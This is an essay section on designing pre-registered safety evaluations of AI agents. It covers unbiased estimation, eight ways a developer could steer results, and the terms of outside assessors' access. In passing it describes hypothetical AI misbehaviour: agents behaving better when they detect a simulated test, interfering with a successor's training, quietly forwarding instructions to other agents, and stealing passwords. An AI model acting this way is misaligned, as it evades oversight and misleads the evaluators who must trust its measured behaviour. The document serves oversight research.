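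### Why a biased analyst can still be useful

The people who know most about an agent often work for its developer, and they may know which judge will do well. *Optimal Estimation When Researcher and Social Preferences Are Misaligned* (Spiess, 2025) studies how to use the knowledge of an investigator who also wants a particular answer. In the model, a designer such as a journal or the FDA wants a precise estimate of a treatment's average effect. The designer can restrict which estimators the investigator uses but doesn't know the investigator's motives.

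Let τ be the true effect, τ̂ the estimate and t the answer that the investigator would like. Suppose the investigator tries to keep the estimate close to t, and minimises

E(τ̂ − t)² = Var(τ̂) + (E τ̂ − t)².

Without restrictions, the investigator can reduce the second term by choosing an estimator biased towards t. If the designer allows only unbiased estimators, E τ̂ always equals τ, so the second term becomes (τ − t)² and the investigator can't change it. The investigator can then only reduce the variance, which the designer also wants.

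Spiess's 2017 draft illustrates this with a worker who would earn $1,190 after job training and $1,080 without it, so the true effect is $110. A coin toss decides whether the worker gets the training. A crude unbiased estimator doubles the worker's earnings and makes the result negative if there was no training. It gives either $2,380 or −$2,160, which average to $110, but its standard error is $2,270.

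If the investigator predicts earnings of $1,100 from other workers' data and subtracts that prediction before doubling, the estimate becomes either $180 or $40. These still average $110, and the standard error falls to $70. With a poor prediction of $3,000, the estimate would be −$3,620 or $3,840, which is far less precise but still averages $110.

The prediction must not use the worker's own earnings or the result of the coin toss. Spiess proves that, when each person's chance of treatment is known, every unbiased estimator has this form, with each person's prediction based only on other people's data. An investigator restricted to unbiased estimators therefore has to split the sample.

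This leads to two kinds of plan. In the first, the investigator commits to an algorithm that searches for good predictions. Spiess mentions the selection method used in SEARCH as similar in spirit. In the second, the investigator commits only to dividing the data among several researchers. Each researcher can try any number of models on their share, and returns a prediction formula that the team applies to data the researcher hasn't seen. Under fairly general conditions, this second plan can be as precise as the best possible method in large samples with two researchers.

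Two analysts could use the second kind of plan in the office test. Each would get 250 human-labelled runs, try any judges and adjustments they liked, and hand over a formula for the other 250. They wouldn't need a written candidate set or selection rule, as long as they never shared their data. The three academics who objected to the EMA's draft guideline had proposed something similar for drug trials.

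### Where the theory stops protecting an AI evaluation

Spiess assumes that the treatment is assigned at random. A test of one agent has no treatment, but choosing runs for human labelling at random gives the same protection against a poor judge, which then makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. There is no comparable safeguard for the choice of tasks, the agent's tools or the list of forbidden actions. These choices determine the estimand, which Spiess takes as settled.

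The theory also requires the investigator to commit before seeing the data, but a developer can run its agent privately before committing. Spiess considers a single experiment and leaves out the decision whether to publish. Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025) include that decision in a model of how journals should choose papers when researchers decide which studies to run and may manipulate the findings.

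The assumption about motives can also fail. Spiess points out that an investigator who hopes not to find an effect may prefer a noisy estimator, even if it is unbiased. AI developers are often in this position. Suppose an agent's true violation rate is 12%, and it fails only if the whole one-sided interval is above 8%. The agent would pass about 1% of the time with 1,060 human labels but about 62% of the time with 120, which gives the developer a reason to buy fewer labels.

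The invented plan removes this incentive by requiring the whole interval to be below 8%. The same agent would then pass less than 1% of the time with either number of labels.

### Eight ways to steer the plan

The table lists ways someone could still influence the result. It mostly assumes the developer wants a low violation rate, but a critic who wanted a high one could use many of the same methods.

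| Opening | How someone could use it | Countermeasure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocking the candidate set | Add a judge that misses violations and leave out the correction | Allow only candidates that estimate the human-labelled rate, and check each on simulated data | Leaving out a good judge, which makes the result less precise |
| Choosing the selection rule after a pilot | Try several rules and register the one that gives the lowest rate | Lock the rule before the checkpoint exists, and disclose all pilots | Secret pilots on earlier, similar agents |
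| Redrawing the split | Try many seeds and keep the best | Take the seed from a public draw after the lock | Very little, if an outsider runs the code |
| Weak elicitation | Give the agent too little time or poor tools | Report how many tasks it finished, and let outsiders improve the set-up | Better methods that nobody has tried |
| Choosing the checkpoint | Test several and submit the best | Make the developer name one before any official run | Private tests on similar tasks |
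| Excluding runs | Drop crashed or unreadable runs | Count every run started, and treat unreadable logs as violations | Disputes over when a run started |
| Registering several plans | Report only the plan that passed | Use one public registry, and link all plans for the same model | Plans under another organisation's name |
| Not publishing | Keep a failed test secret | Give the evaluator the right to publish by a set date | Redactions, and tests that nobody registered |

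Some of these opportunities for selective reporting matter much more than others. Suppose the estimate varies across redrawn splits with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The lowest of 20 estimates would then be about 0.4 points below the average. Reporting only the lowest could turn an upper bound of 8.2% into a pass, but it would rarely let an agent with a high violation rate pass.

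Weak elicitation can hide much more. Many forbidden actions become possible only late in a task, for example after the agent has found the customer database. Suppose the agent finds the database in 50% of runs with a 30-minute limit and in 90% with a two-hour limit. If it breaks a rule in 10% of the runs where it finds the database, its violation rate is 5% with the short limit and 9% with the long one. Fixing the limit in advance prevents the evaluator from changing it after seeing the results, but not from choosing one that is too short.

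Outside evaluators may also lack the time to do this well. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and said it expected more elicitation effort would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. An agent may also notice that the office is simulated and behave better than it would in a real one. More testing time wouldn't fix that and might give the agent more clues.

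Dropping runs can have a similar effect. Suppose 160 of the 2,000 runs contain a violation, or 8%. If 200 runs crashed, and 60 of these contained a violation before the crash, dropping them leaves 100 violations in 1,800 runs, or 5.6%. An evaluator might drop the crashed runs innocently, because the agent didn't finish the task, but emailing out the customer database is a violation even if the agent then crashes.

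Naming one checkpoint in advance prevents a developer from submitting the luckiest of several, as companies could on Chatbot Arena. It doesn't cover versions that the developer uses internally before a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks arise at that stage, for example if a model interferes with the training of its successor. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. An evaluator could register a separate test for each version that a developer's staff start using, and publish all the results.

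### Who should hold the data and run the code

Several of these countermeasures work only if someone other than the developer carries out the test. The developer must supply the agent but doesn't need to see the tasks, choose the runs for labelling or do the analysis.

The outside evaluator could keep the task bank and run the agent on machines that the developer can't monitor. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record every task it receives. In that case, the evaluator should treat those 2,000 tasks as public and use new ones next time. A bank of 10,000 tasks would last five tests.

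Another organisation could hire the people who read the logs and keep the judges' decisions from them. The statistician would receive the labels only after the lock, and would run the code once with everyone watching, as Balzer did for SEARCH. The developer, the evaluator and the registry would each keep a copy of the hash. Outsiders also need to be able to read the code, because a hash can't show whether the code is any good.

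The outside evaluator may have its own reasons to prefer one result. An evaluator that needs the developer to grant it access might avoid giving offense, while one that campaigns for regulation might prefer an alarming figure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. That removes one conflict, but an evaluator without shares can still worry about losing access. The locked code limits what an evaluator with either motive can do with the results.

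### What outside assessors may see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside assessors in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo tests whether models secretly work against their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models.

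The terms differ considerably. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the details of METR's agreement with Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its own terms. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's terms, as do statements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

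| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
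| Other limits on publication | No company veto | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing based on talks with staff, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What the assessor may say about the limits | Whether a redaction was justified | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | How redactions affect its conclusions |

Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves which of its staff can take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers consider the programme far weaker than OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes it but agrees it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam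 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

The ban on publishing results about internal models could produce selective reporting even if everyone behaves honestly. Suppose OpenAI tested ten agents under such terms, released the seven that passed and kept the other three for internal use. The public would see seven passes and no failures. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management would know about the failures. A registry could reduce the problem by listing every test when it begins, even if the result stays confidential.

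Redactions can also prevent readers from checking a conclusion. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help its competitors. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what they covered. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

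Earlier in the year, METR had studied the internal use of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. The difference may come from the subject, because evidence about how fast a company's research is progressing is more useful to its rivals.

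An outside reading is valuable even with these limits. METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August. It agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. People who read only Anthropic's report wouldn't have known that a well-informed outsider had doubts about the threshold.

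Before the first run of the office test, the developer and evaluator could agree on what to publish. The violation rate, its upper bound, the number of crashed runs and the choice of judge would reveal almost nothing about how to build the agent. A developer that had already agreed to publish these results would find it hard to call them trade secrets later.

The agreement should also limit delays. OpenAI can ask its assessors to postpone publication, and its principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems first (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for some findings. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities that criminals could soon exploit and that have a specific technical fix, but it puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category.

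An agent that breaks rules in 9% of office tasks would probably belong in that separate category. Publishing the rate wouldn't tell an attacker what to do, so the evaluator could publish it immediately and hold back only the logs that reveal a security hole. If the result came out two months after the release, companies would have spent that time using the agent without knowing about the problem.

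### The case against registering

Vaccaro accepts that a fixed plan may force researchers to report an analysis they later recognise as poor. In the office test, the list of twelve forbidden actions might omit something that turns out to be dangerous, such as the agent quietly forwarding its own instructions to another agent. This would not count as a violation, so the agent could pass. The evaluator should still report it as an unplanned finding, and the developer should consider it before release.

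This is a good reason not to let a pass settle the decision automatically. But the evaluator can let unplanned evidence count against a pass without letting it excuse a failure. Unplanned evidence could then only hurt the developer, who would object that this is unfair. But a developer that learns why its agent failed can change the agent and register a new test.

A related objection is that people discover many dangerous behaviours by exploring. METR's planned work at OpenAI depends on such exploration. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and revise its searches as it goes. Listing every search in advance would make METR worse at finding things nobody expected.

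Vaccaro replies that researchers can still explore if they label the work as exploratory and confirm surprising results in a registered study. Even this requirement may be too strict for safety work. One authentic log in which an agent steals a password proves that the agent can do it, however many logs the evaluator searched to find it. The number searched matters when someone uses the log to claim that the behaviour is common, or the lack of such logs to claim that it is rare. Registration is therefore most useful for rates, comparisons and claims of safety.

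Registration also takes time and money. The 500 hours of reading in the invented plan would take one person about three months, or ten people little more than a week. The developer would also have to pay for the task bank, the outside evaluator and the statistician. A large developer can easily afford this for a major release, but a university group may not be able to. A strict rule could therefore leave most published safety research to the companies it is meant to check. A university group could register a smaller test and accept a wider interval.

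Models also change quickly. A company may change a model without changing its name, so Vaccaro recommends keeping complete records of what researchers sent and received. An evaluator can reuse most of a plan for the next model, including the code, the labelling guide and the selection rule. The tasks and elicitation will need to change more often, and they can also most easily change the result.

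Another objection in Vaccaro's paper is that any single set-up is arbitrary. An agent that rarely breaks rules with one system prompt may often break them with another. Researchers can register a set of prompts and settings and a rule for combining the results. The office test could use three system prompts and require the agent to pass with its worst one. If the agent were equally safe with all three, and the estimates had independent errors with a standard error of 0.9 points each, the highest of the three estimates would be about 0.8 points too high on average. A developer might accept this overestimate as extra caution, or pay for more labels to reduce it.

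Some machine learning researchers would rather publish their code and let others rerun the experiment. This works less well for safety tests, because the evaluator has to hide the tasks from developers and may not be able to publish logs that contain dangerous information. Even where outsiders can rerun everything, Vaccaro doubts that busy reviewers will pay to test alternative set-ups, whereas the original researchers already know which ones they tried.

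Registration can make a weak test look rigorous, and this seems to be the hardest objection to answer. A developer could register easy tasks, a short time limit and a narrow list of forbidden actions, then follow the plan perfectly. The registry would show no deviations, and a news report might call the agent "independently verified". Outside experts could review the plan before it is locked, when nobody knows whether a stricter definition would make the agent fail. They would need enough independence to reject the plan, which a time stamp or hash can't provide.
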